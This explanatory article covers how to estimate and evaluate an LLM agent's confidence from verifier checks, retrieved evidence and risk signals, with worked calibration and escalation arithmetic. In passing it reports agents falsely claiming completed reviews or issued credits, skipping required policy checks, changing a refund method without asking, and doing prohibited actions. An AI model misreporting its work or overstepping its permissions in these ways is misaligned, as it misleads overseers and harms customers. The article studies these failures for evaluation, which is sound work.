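# Estimating an LLM agent's confidence from retrieved evidence, verifier checks and risk signals, and how reliable the estimates are

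## What a confidence estimate for an agent is and how it is tested

A confidence estimate for an LLM agent is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the agent got something right. An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling a tool, such as a database search or a payment function, reading the result, and using it to choose the next step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model controls the course of the work, which excludes simple chatbots. An agent's trajectory is the complete record of one run (the task, each action, and each observation). *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) treats a confidence estimator as a function that takes a trajectory and returns an estimated probability of success.

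People who rely on an agent need a confidence estimate for each run, because its average success rate is little help in judging a single run. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday workplace tasks, the best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it succeeded every time on half, and on 34% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Within each of these inconsistent tasks, the agent and the task were the same, so only something in the run itself can distinguish a success from a failure. In half of these tasks, a failing run also did something the task had prohibited.

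### A refund in progress

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to return a $990 tablet and asks for the refund to go to a credit card. The shop's support agent looks up the order, retrieves the refund policy, drafts a reply promising the refund, and is about to call the function that issues it. (The case is adapted from a retail task that *LedgerAgent* (2026) traces turn by turn. The task comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.) What could someone check before the refund is issued to judge whether it is correct?

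The retrieved policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's file, and the order record shows that the customer paid with a gift card. A grounding check tests whether retrieved or observed evidence supports what the agent claims. Here it should find no support for "I'll refund your credit card".

Another option is to rerun the agent on the same request with the payment function switched off. If three of five runs propose the credit card and two propose the gift card, the disagreement is a sign that the choice may be wrong. If all five propose the credit card, the agreement is falsely reassuring, because an agent can misread the same clause the same way every time.

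A verifier is any program or model that scores or approves an agent's output or action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a second model or a rule-based checker that evaluates each step. A policy verifier tests an action against written rules. In the *LedgerAgent* trace, a policy verifier compared the requested card with the payment method on record, stopped the call, and returned the reason to the model, which then completed the task correctly.

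Finally, $990 is a fair amount of money, and a shop may struggle to get it back. A risk signal is an indication that a request or action could do serious or irreversible harm. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The guide lists large refunds among the actions that call for human oversight, at least until the agent has earned some trust. Handing the decision to a person or a stronger system in this way is escalation. But a risk signal concerns the price of a mistake, and the price may have nothing to do with the odds. Had the customer paid by credit card, the same refund would be correct and exactly as large. (The price does bear on how sure one should be before acting.)

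All of these are proxy signals, observable stand-ins for an unknown probability of error. None starts out as a probability of error. *Confidence as Control*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues of how systems use such signals, applies the word "confidence" to token probabilities, agreement among samples, verifier scores and retrieval signals, and acknowledges that these share a use, not a probabilistic meaning. A signal expressed as a decimal is easy to mistake for a probability. For example, *AgentTrust* (2026), a system for intercepting risky tool calls, uses a fixed table that sets "confidence" to 0.95 if it finds both a risk pattern and a policy violation, and to 0.80 if it finds only one.

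A model's own statement of how confident it is, called verbalized confidence, is easy to collect but tends to be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of a sample of software tasks from SWE-bench Pro but predicted a 77% success rate. Newer models are also overconfident, to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) found every model it tested overconfident about command-line tasks, by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Agents also differ in how reliably they report that a task is done. In tests of computer-use agents, *CURA* (2026) found such claims correct 80.7% of the time for Qwen3.7-plus and 44.9% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

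### Claims, actions and tasks

In the refund case, "Was the agent right?" can mean at least three things. It can mean whether each claim in the reply is true, whether the agent's action, the payment, complies with the shop's rules, or whether the task as a whole succeeds, with the customer ending up with the refund they were due. People often confuse these, but an agent can easily be right in one sense and wrong in another.

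*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a refund desk where an agent can complete the task and make only true claims while breaking the rules. The written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, and confirm eligibility before paying. The payment tool enforces none of these steps and, like a real payment service, will refund an order whose eligibility nobody confirmed. If the agent skips the eligibility check on an order that qualifies for a full refund, the customer still gets the right amount and the same reply, word for word, as in a proper run, so nobody can detect the violation from the reply. Mohammadi's rule checker, which reads the agent's steps, caught all 50 runs with a skipped check. It caught none of the 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise, because its rules don't cover the wording of replies.

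An agent can also make a false claim while leaving the records correct. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task in which the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no available tool can issue one. An agent that confirms the credit anyway has changed no account, so inspecting the database reveals no error. An agent's claims about its own work can be false in the same way. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave coding agents files to review, across twelve models, and found that they left some unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

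An agent can also break a requirement partway through a task and still finish in an acceptable state. In one run from *BizAgentBench* (2026), a customer needed two payments made while keeping at least $20 in an account throughout. The agent made both payments and the account finished at $28.66, but the balance had dropped to zero before then.

This also happens when nobody has planted the fault. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, had scored as successes, with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as the agents. Between 27% and 78% of these successes, depending on the model and the domain, contained a violation that the benchmark had missed. In one, Kimi-K2-Thinking changed a flight booking exactly as the benchmark expected, but it had told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., and when the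 customer's chosen refund method failed, it switched to another without asking. The top of the range is high partly because the test is strict, and a single slip on any of six criteria, however minor, disqualifies a run. GPT-5 also did the judging, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and upheld 124, so these are mostly real violations.

A signal can be good evidence about one of these targets and poor evidence about another. A grounding check tests claims and a policy verifier tests actions, but neither directly tests whether the customer got what they were owed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) argues that only the final outcome is a usable target for long tasks, because many different actions may be acceptable at any given step, so "was this step correct?" has no single answer. That seems right for an agent exploring a website,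 but less so for a payment, where a written rule settles whether the step is allowed and the person approving it wants to know whether it is. A figure for how well a score "predicts correctness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which target was used.

### Ten runs, scored by hand

A confidence score should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the runs that score 0.8 should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures.

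Suppose the refund agent handles ten requests, and a person later reads each trajectory and marks the whole task as a success or a failure. Six succeed. The table gives three invented scores for each run. The evidence score comes from grounding and policy checks. The inflated score ranks the runs in the same order as the evidence score but never drops below 0.7. The flat score is 0.6 for every run, the agent's average success rate.

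| Run | Outcome | Evidence score | Inflated score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | failure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | success | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | failure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 | success | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 9 | failure | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | failure | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

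**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is computed by sorting the runs into bins of similar score and averaging the gaps between each bin's average score and its success rate, weighted by the bin's share of the runs. For the evidence score, four of the five runs at 0.9 succeeded (gap 0.10), one of the two at 0.5 (gap 0), and one of the three at 0.2 (gap 0.13). The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.13, or 0.09. For the inflated score, the gaps are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.37, and the ECE is 0.22. The flat score has an ECE of zero because all its runs fall in one bin, where the average score and the success rate are both 0.6.

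So the flat score wins, but it is useless because it gives run 1 and run 10 the same number. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) states that a constant score equal to the success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which cases are more likely to be correct. Something close to this happens in real evaluations. King and colleagues tested a score that a second model, Qwen-3.8 27B, computed from the token probabilities of an agent's final action. On coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, its ECE was only 0.10 because the scores clustered around 0.69 and the agents succeeded 73% of the time. The score was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

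**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, shows this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. With the evidence score, runs 1 to 4 each score above three failures and tie with run 5, which gives 14 points. Run 6 scores above runs 9 and 10 and ties with run 7, which adds 2.5. Run 8 ties with runs 9 and 10, which adds 1. The total is 17.5 out of 24, or 0.73. The flat score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. The score that King and colleagues tested got 0.47. AUROC doesn't detect the inflation, though. The inflated score gets the same 0.73 as the evidence score because, as *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

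**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0; lower is better. For the flat score, each success contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and each failure 0.6² = 0.36, which averages to 0.240. The evidence score comes to 0.207 and the inflated score to 0.260. Lin and colleagues recall an old decomposition that explains the order. The Brier score equals a base-rate term (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating good cases from bad:

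- evidence score: 0.240 + 0.010 − 0.043 = 0.207
- inflated score: 0.240 + 0.063 − 0.043 = 0.260
- flat score: 0.240 + 0 − 0 = 0.240

The inflated score earns the same credit as the evidence score, but its penalty for exaggeration is larger than that credit. With enough past runs, someone could in principle correct the exaggeration by learning that "0.7" from this score means about one in three, and relabelling it. Relabelling cannot improve the flat score in the same way, because the flat score gives every run the same number.

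**Coverage** is the share of cases the agent handles without passing them to a person. If the shop lets the agent act alone only when the evidence score is at least 0.75, the agent handles runs 1 to 5, which gives 50% coverage and an 80% success rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises coverage to 70% and cuts the success rate to 71%. With the flat score, the shop can only let the agent handle all ten runs, at a 60% success rate, or none. Calibration still matters if the shop fixes the threshold in advance, because at 0.75 the inflated score lets through seven runs instead of five. Run 5 fails even though its score passes every sensible threshold here, and a good average does not rule out such confident failures.

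ECE depends on how the scores are binned. If all ten evidence scores go into a single bin, their average is 0.61 and the success rate is 0.60, so the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.01 even though the scores haven't changed. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method ranks best. King and colleagues therefore recomputed their results with 5 to 20 bins, and their ranking largely stayed the same.

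A score can also reach a high AUROC just by recognising easy requests. If runs 1 to 5 were routine returns and runs 8 to 10 were disputes over damaged goods, a score could do well without detecting anything about how the agent handled them. Hathidara lists three reasons why a score taken during a run might rank correctly: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is nearly over. Pooling all the steps of all the runs mixes these reasons together. On recorded runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, in two text games and a simulated web shop, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. Hathidara's remedy is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. A score that only separates easy requests from hard ones could be enough for a shop deciding which requests to route to the agent,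 but the person reviewing the $990 refund needs one that passes this stricter comparison.

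## What probability theory says about indirect confidence signals

Some limits on confidence estimates follow from arithmetic alone, so they apply to any model, however capable.

### From steps to runs

Even if a monitor's confidence in each of the refund agent's steps is perfectly calibrated, the product of those confidences can be too low or too high as an estimate of the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin toss. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 per step is calibrated. The product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If step one instead succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, 0.5 per step is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but no run succeeds.

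Calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine how likely the whole run is to succeed, and the range of possible values can widen as runs get longer. For example, an agent might take twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time, so 95% confidence in each step is calibrated. If the errors are independent, all twenty steps succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If all twenty depend on one thing, such as whether the agent opened the right customer's record, they succeed or fail together and the probability is 0.95. If each step fails in a different 5% of runs, every run contains exactly one failure and the probability is zero.

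Multiplying is valid if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds *given that every earlier step did*. The product of ordinary success rates goes wrong to the extent that this conditional chance differs from the step's overall success rate, p. Lin and colleagues show that the gap equals

ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

where R is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded and ρ is the correlation between this step's success and a clean record so far. Adding up the sizes of the gaps gives an upper bound on the product's error. The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer, so a weak correlation matters more late in a run. If 38% of runs are still clean after nineteen steps, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the twentieth step's chance from 0.95 to about 0.98. The bound itself soon becomes useless. For twenty steps at 0.9 each, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13,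 and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

In practice errors seem to cluster. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that one step off the usual solution path raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off it. Clustering makes the product too low, as Lin and colleagues found on recorded agent runs. But a product of an agent's own confidence scores can be far too high, because overconfidence at each step compounds. If an agent reports 0.99 for steps that succeed 95% of the time, the product after twenty steps is 0.82, while the true chance of success is 0.36 if errors are independent. Clustering cannot explain such an overestimate, which suggests that the step scores are inflated.

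Estimating the conditional chances directly takes a lot of data, because the estimate for each step can use only runs with no earlier failures. If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, about 377 of 1,000 recorded runs reach step 20 without a failure, and about six reach step 100.

All of this assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail. But agents can retry failed calls and correct their own mistakes, and the product of the step probabilities then estimates the chance of a flawless run, not the chance of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the product only as a baseline (at 0.99 per step it drops below one half at step 69) and offers a small model with recovery. In this model, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for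 good with probability 0.05 or recovers with probability r. If r is zero, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, which is what the product rule gives. If r is 0.25, about 60% are clean, because recovery is then five times as likely as final failure and only one error in six is fatal. The parameters are illustrative, but they show how far off the product can be for an agent that notices its mistakes.

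*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate reliability from recorded runs. It sorts steps into a few states, counts how often agents move from each state to the others, and computes the chance of reaching success before failure, allowing for loops and retries. Suppose an agent has a 0.10 chance of finishing the task at each step, a 0.02 chance of failing for good, and otherwise keeps working. Its chance of eventually succeeding is 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83, however many steps that takes. On seven controlled sets of runs, the fitted model predicted the probability of success by a given step to within about 0.05 on runs it had not seen, but the paper leaves testing on raw runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work. The method also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, which is questionable for agents because a run with a false belief in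 its context can look exactly like a run without one.

Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that these agents often had the evidence they needed and didn't use it, but we can't estimate the recovery rate from this sample because it includes only failed runs.

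### How often a flag is right

Suppose a verifier flags 90% of the runs that fail and passes 80% of the runs that succeed. These two figures aren't enough to work out how often a flag is right, because that also depends on what share of all runs fail. The table shows what happens to 1,000 runs.

| | 30% of runs fail | 5% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Successful runs flagged | 140 | 190 |
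| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 19% |
| Failures among passed runs | 30 of 590 (5.1%) | 5 of 765 (0.7%) |

By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of failure by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, whatever those odds were before. The verifier is equally good in both columns, and its AUROC would be the same. When an agent improves, a flag from the same verifier becomes less likely to be right, and a team used to trusting flags may be slow to notice. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) attributes problems with medical screening for rare diseases and false discoveries in science to the same arithmetic.

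When failures are rare, reducing false flags makes a verifier's flags much more reliable than catching the last few failures does. In the 5% column, a verifier that caught every failure but wrongly flagged 20% of successes would be right in only 21% of its flags. One that caught the same 90% of failures but wrongly flagged only 5% of successes would be right in 49%.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how often models catch bad scientific references, meaning fabricated or inaccurate ones, and how often they wrongly flag good ones. Claude Opus 4.7, tested in September 2026, caught 90.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the good ones. On the benchmark, where 54% of references are bad, about 87% of its flags are therefore right. If 2% of references were bad, only about one flag in nine would be right. At that 2% rate, the share for the other models tested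 without search tools ranges from one in six for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which misses more than half of the bad references, to one in 39 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A benchmark with roughly equal numbers of good and bad cases works well for measuring the two rates, but its share of correct flags is a poor guide to the share in real use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors for unethical behaviour, therefore recalculates precision (the share of flags that are right) assuming 8% of cases are bad. None of the models it tested combined acceptable precision with few enough misses.

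Calibration also doesn't determine a threshold's false alarm rate, the share of successful runs it would stop. Suppose every run in a batch of hard requests scores 0.4, and 40% of them would succeed if allowed to finish. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a system that stops every run scoring below 0.5 will stop all the successful ones. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that calibration does not control the false alarm rate, and offers a sequential test that does.

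How much a second check helps depends on how strongly its errors are correlated with those of the first. Suppose 5% of runs fail, a grounding check and a policy verifier both have the rates in the table, and both flag a run. If their errors are independent among failed runs and among successful ones, each flag multiplies the odds of failure by 4.5, and the probability of failure reaches 52%. If the two checks always agree, perhaps because they rely on the same misread order record, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 19%. As with the steps of a run, someone has to measure the correlation.

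### How sure is sure enough

Say a mistake costs L and passing the case to a person costs e. If the agent acts with a probability p of being right, the average cost of mistakes is (1 − p) × L. Acting is cheaper than escalating when that is less than e, which means when

p > 1 − e/L

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises expected cost if p is calibrated. Suppose a review takes $5 of staff time and a wrong refund loses the full amount. The probability of success must then be above 0.75 for a $20 refund and above 0.995 for a $1,000 refund, about the price of the tablet. With a calibrated score of 0.9, the agent should issue the $20 refund but send the $1,000 refund for review, because issuing it would lose $100 on average to save $5 of staff time.

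The refund amount changed the threshold but not the probability of error. A risk signal therefore belongs in L, and evidence about correctness belongs in p. If a system lowers its "confidence" because the refund is large, that figure is no longer the probability of being right, and if its threshold also rises with the amount, the system counts the stakes twice. Large refunds may well go wrong more often than small ones, but someone would have to check past cases to find out.

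High stakes also make calibration errors expensive. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in p shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. An agent that is overconfident by 0.1 will issue $20 refunds when its true chance of being right is as low as 0.65, where the expected loss is $7, compared with $5 for a review. It will issue $1,000 refunds when that chance is as low as 0.895, where the expected loss is $105. It is also hard to confirm that a score of 0.995 is accurate. Even if every past run with that score had succeeded, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 runs.

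The base-rate arithmetic and the cost threshold together show when a verifier is worth having. In the 5% column, a flagged run still succeeds 81% of the time, and a passed run succeeds 99.3% of the time. For a $20 refund, both rates are above the 75% threshold, so the shop should ignore the flag and pay. For a $1,000 refund, both are below the 99.5% threshold, so the shop should review the case even if the verifier passed it. The verifier changes the decision only for refunds between about $26 and $765. A better verifier would widen that range, but any verifier that makes mistakes will have a limited range.

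The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer also gets 2% of cases wrong, and those errors cost the same as the agent's, the threshold falls by 0.02, to 0.975 for the $1,000 refund. Lin and colleagues argue for estimating how much better the outcome would be if someone stepped in now than if the agent carried on. Two runs can be equally likely to fail while only one is worth interrupting. An agent that has opened the wrong file can close it, but once it has sent an email to the wrong person, a reviewer may be able to do little about it.

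### Scoring a stream of probabilities

Someone monitoring an agent wants confidence estimates throughout the run, not only at the end. After each step, the ideal estimate is the probability that the run will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. It can rise after a useful search and fall after a bad payment. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, worked out what the usual metrics don't measure about such a sequence of estimates.

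AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, but in their data the size of the values also mattered a lot. They recorded the verbalized confidence of Gemma 4 31B on 201 runs of τ²-bench, where most values were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Then they corrected the values with a curve fitted on separate runs. AUROC changed by 0.01, while the average log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, improved by 5.67. The improvement was so large partly because the log score sets no limit on the penalty for false certainty. The uncorrected values had scored far worse than a constant forecast at the agent's average success rate, and the corrected values beat that forecast by only 0.008.

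Trajectory ECE reduces each stream to a single number, such as its last or average value, and computes ECE on the results. As with ordinary ECE, a constant forecast can score perfectly. Pooling forecasts from different steps of a run can also hide errors. Suppose an agent reports 0.7 equally often at step 2 and step 18, and the runs succeed 85% of the time when the report comes at step 2 but 55% when it comes at step 18. The pooled success rate is 70%, so calibration looks perfect even though the agent is off by 15 points at each step. Lin and colleagues therefore require calibration at each checkpoint separately.

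Scoring a single summary number with the Brier score creates a different problem, because an honest stream can score worse than a dishonest one. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, the refund agent has a 0.5 chance of success before it looks up the order. The lookup then raises that chance to 0.7 or lowers it to 0.3, with equal probability. The table shows expected Brier scores (lower is better) for the honest stream, one that starts at a false 1.0, and one that exaggerates after the lookup by reporting 0.9 or 0.1.

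| What the evaluator scores | Honest (0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3) | False start (1.0, then 0.7 or 0.3) | Exaggerated (0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Average value | 0.220 | 0.283 | 0.210 |
| Lowest value | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Every value, then averaged | 0.230 | 0.355 | 0.250 |

Scoring only the last value doesn't penalise the false start, because the 1.0 is never scored. Scoring the average favours exaggeration, since a forecaster has to overshoot at the second step to bring the average to the right value. Scoring the lowest value favours the false start. The honest stream gets the best score, with no ties, only in the bottom row.

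The bottom row is a proper scoring rule for the whole stream. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Raghu and colleagues score each step's forecast against the final outcome with a strictly proper rule, such as the Brier or log score, and add up the results with fixed positive weights. Given the history so far, the true probability has the best expected score at every step, so a stream that departs from it at any step has a worse expected total. The proof doesn't require the steps to be independent, so it applies to agents, whose steps usually depend on earlier ones. A good total doesn't show whether a forecaster ranks runs well or is only well calibrated, so AUROC is still useful alongside it.

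A forecast can only be scored against an outcome, but many benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, which can leave a run without one. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Raghu and colleagues excluded runs that ended in malformed output, and 145 of the remaining 308 had hit the step limit. These runs were about three times as long as the completed ones, yet the agent's stated confidence was almost the same. An evaluator who drops them tests the confidence estimates only on the easier half of the runs. Counting them all as failures is simple but favours low forecasts, and here it improved the average log score by 0.159 although no forecast changed. The exact version of Raghu and colleagues' score requires an estimate of how likely each interrupted run was to succeed, which an evaluator can get by resuming the run many times from where it stopped.

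## Benchmark tests of retrieved evidence as a sign of correctness

The refund agent searches the shop's policy pages and adds the results to its context before it promises anything. This is an example of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever picks passages from a collection and a language model uses them to answer. To judge whether the answer is right, one can check how well the retrieved passages match the query, whether they contain enough to answer it, and whether they support the model's answer. Most benchmarks of these signals use factual questions with short answers, so they test claims and provide little evidence about actions or whole tasks.

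### Match, sufficiency and support

Match scores take almost no extra computation, because the retriever computes them anyway. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) uses the common kinds. BM25 counts how often the query's words occur in a passage, gives rare words more weight and corrects for passage length. A dense retriever turns the query and the passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how closely they point the same way (their cosine similarity). This lets it match "money back" with "refund". A reranker is slower but usually more accurate, because it processes the query and the passage together. None of these scores depends on the answer, so the refund agent could retrieve the right clause with the top score and still misread it.

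A developer can use past cases to choose a threshold for a match score, even though the score isn't a probability. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, did this with conformal prediction. Using questions with known source documents, they set the threshold so that 90% of the correct passages scored above it. About 90% of new correct passages should then score above it too, if they resemble the old ones. Geissler and colleagues also state the guarantee as the chance that a passage above the threshold is correct. The calibration doesn't establish that chance, because it also depends on what share of the retrieved passages are correct, as with a verifier's flags.

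Even the valid guarantee fails if the retriever misses the correct passages. About 90% of questions should have at least one passage above the threshold. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google, 91% did, but on two sets of financial questions only 76% and 61% did. On those two sets, discarding the passages below the threshold lowered the share of consistent answers from Llama-3-8B, a small 2024 model, by 10 and 16 percentage points. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calibrates supporting and contradicting evidence separately. Its guarantee of including the relevant evidence holds for any scorer if that evidence is among the candidates, but the quality of the final verdicts still depends on the scorer.

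Retrieving passages that better match the question doesn't reliably lead to better-supported answers. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five retrieval methods on 250 biomedical questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to write the answers. The precision of the retrieved passages ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, but the answers' faithfulness, a score for agreement with the passages, stayed between 0.893 and 0.902. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found a correlation of −0.01 between ranking quality and faithfulness across 113 system configurations. Both studies compared systems, so match scores could still help rank individual answers within one system.

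Sufficiency is a stricter requirement than match. A passage about the 30-day return window is relevant to the customer's request but doesn't settle where the money may go. Settling that takes both the clause on payment methods and the order record. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) therefore treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. Its verifier compares each claim in a proposed answer with each passage and estimates whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. It then combines these results with measures of coverage, uncertainty and retrieval quality to classify the evidence as supporting, refuting or insufficient. The system answers only when the evidence is classified as supporting. The paper also concludes that judging sufficiency in controlled tests is a different problem from detecting the errors that models make naturally, so a good score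 on one may not carry over to the other.

A support score starts from the answer. The evaluator splits the answer into separate claims, tests each against the passages, and takes the share that pass. Suppose the refund agent writes that the tablet arrived on 3 May, that it qualifies for a return, and that the money will go to a credit card. If the evidence supports only the first two claims, the score is 0.67. An early version of this method, FActScore, found support for 58% of the claims in biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recounts. (For agents, King and colleagues build a graph of claims from the evidence in the whole trajectory.)

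The comparison usually falls to a second language model or to a smaller model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. Evaluators differ in how they count neutral passages. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, scores the answer as a whole, with higher values meaning more risk:

evidence risk = (1 − (E − C)/K) / 2

Here E of the K passages entail the answer and C contradict it. The score is 0 if every passage entails the answer, 0.5 if all are neutral and 1 if all contradict it. If one of five passages rules out the credit card and the other four don't mention payment, the score is only 0.6, because the four irrelevant passages count as neutral and pull it toward 0.5.

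### A blended score

*AB-RAG* combines three signals into one confidence value and retrieves more passages if the value is below 0.6:

confidence = 0.7 × S₁ + 0.05 × S₂ + 0.25 × S₃

S₁ is the model's own certainty. For models that expose token probabilities, it is the average probability of the answer's tokens; for others, it is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the most common one. S₂ is the cosine similarity between the answer and the evidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. S₃ is the variance of the reranker's scores, also rescaled. Kamthan first subtracted S₃, expecting high variance to indicate uncertain retrieval, but added it instead after finding that high variance was associated with correct answers. High variance suggests that the reranker has separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

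The weights leave the evidence almost no influence. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so S₃ adds at most 0.06, and S₂ adds at most 0.05. Confidence is at least 0.70 if all three samples agree and at most 0.58 if only two do, so at a threshold of 0.6 the decision depends only on whether all three agree. Kamthan also reports individual confidence values of 0.22 and 0.83, which this formula cannot produce with three samples, so the reported runs probably used other weights.

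Each signal's own AUROC doesn't depend on the weights. Kamthan measured these AUROCs on about 200 questions per row, from HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from two passages, and TriviaQA, where one passage is usually enough.

| Model and benchmark | Blend | S₁, certainty | S₂, similarity to evidence | S₃, reranker variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 |
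| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 |

In every row, the model's certainty alone ranked answers better than the blend did. For Claude Haiku, similarity to the evidence ranked answers worse than guessing would. Kamthan attributes this to comparing two-word answers with hundred-word passages, which mostly measures the difference in length. That would explain a score near 0.5, the level of guessing, but not one near 0.35. The marking may explain the rest. It required an exact match, so "Wichita, Kansas" was marked wrong when the expected answer was "Wichita", and wordier answers like this are probably more similar to the passages.

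### When every sample uses the same wrong passages

Agreement among sampled answers did best in Kamthan's tests, but it can fail if the samples all rely on the same bad search. Julka gives the example of a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the retriever returns material on Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and all five sampled answers name him.

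Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. Each sample starts from the same empty or wrong search result, so sampling again changes the wording but not the evidence. To see how common this might be, Julka ran GPT-4o-mini five times per question on six sets of medical and general-knowledge questions. In one condition, a dense retriever supplied the passages. In the other, a graph retriever looked up the question's entities in a network built from the same documents and followed the links, with ordinary text search as a fallback. All five samples agreed for 42% of the 339 wrong answers with graph retrieval and 59% of the 280 wrong answers with dense retrieval.

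More samples helped only a little. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts, 79% of the errors with dense retrieval showed no disagreement in five samples, and 68% showed none in twenty. Julka treats these figures as upper bounds on the share of errors caused by lock-in, because a model can also repeat a wrong answer despite good passages. The figures also come from one small model. Still, a method that uses only disagreement cannot rank these errors below correct answers that are equally unanimous.

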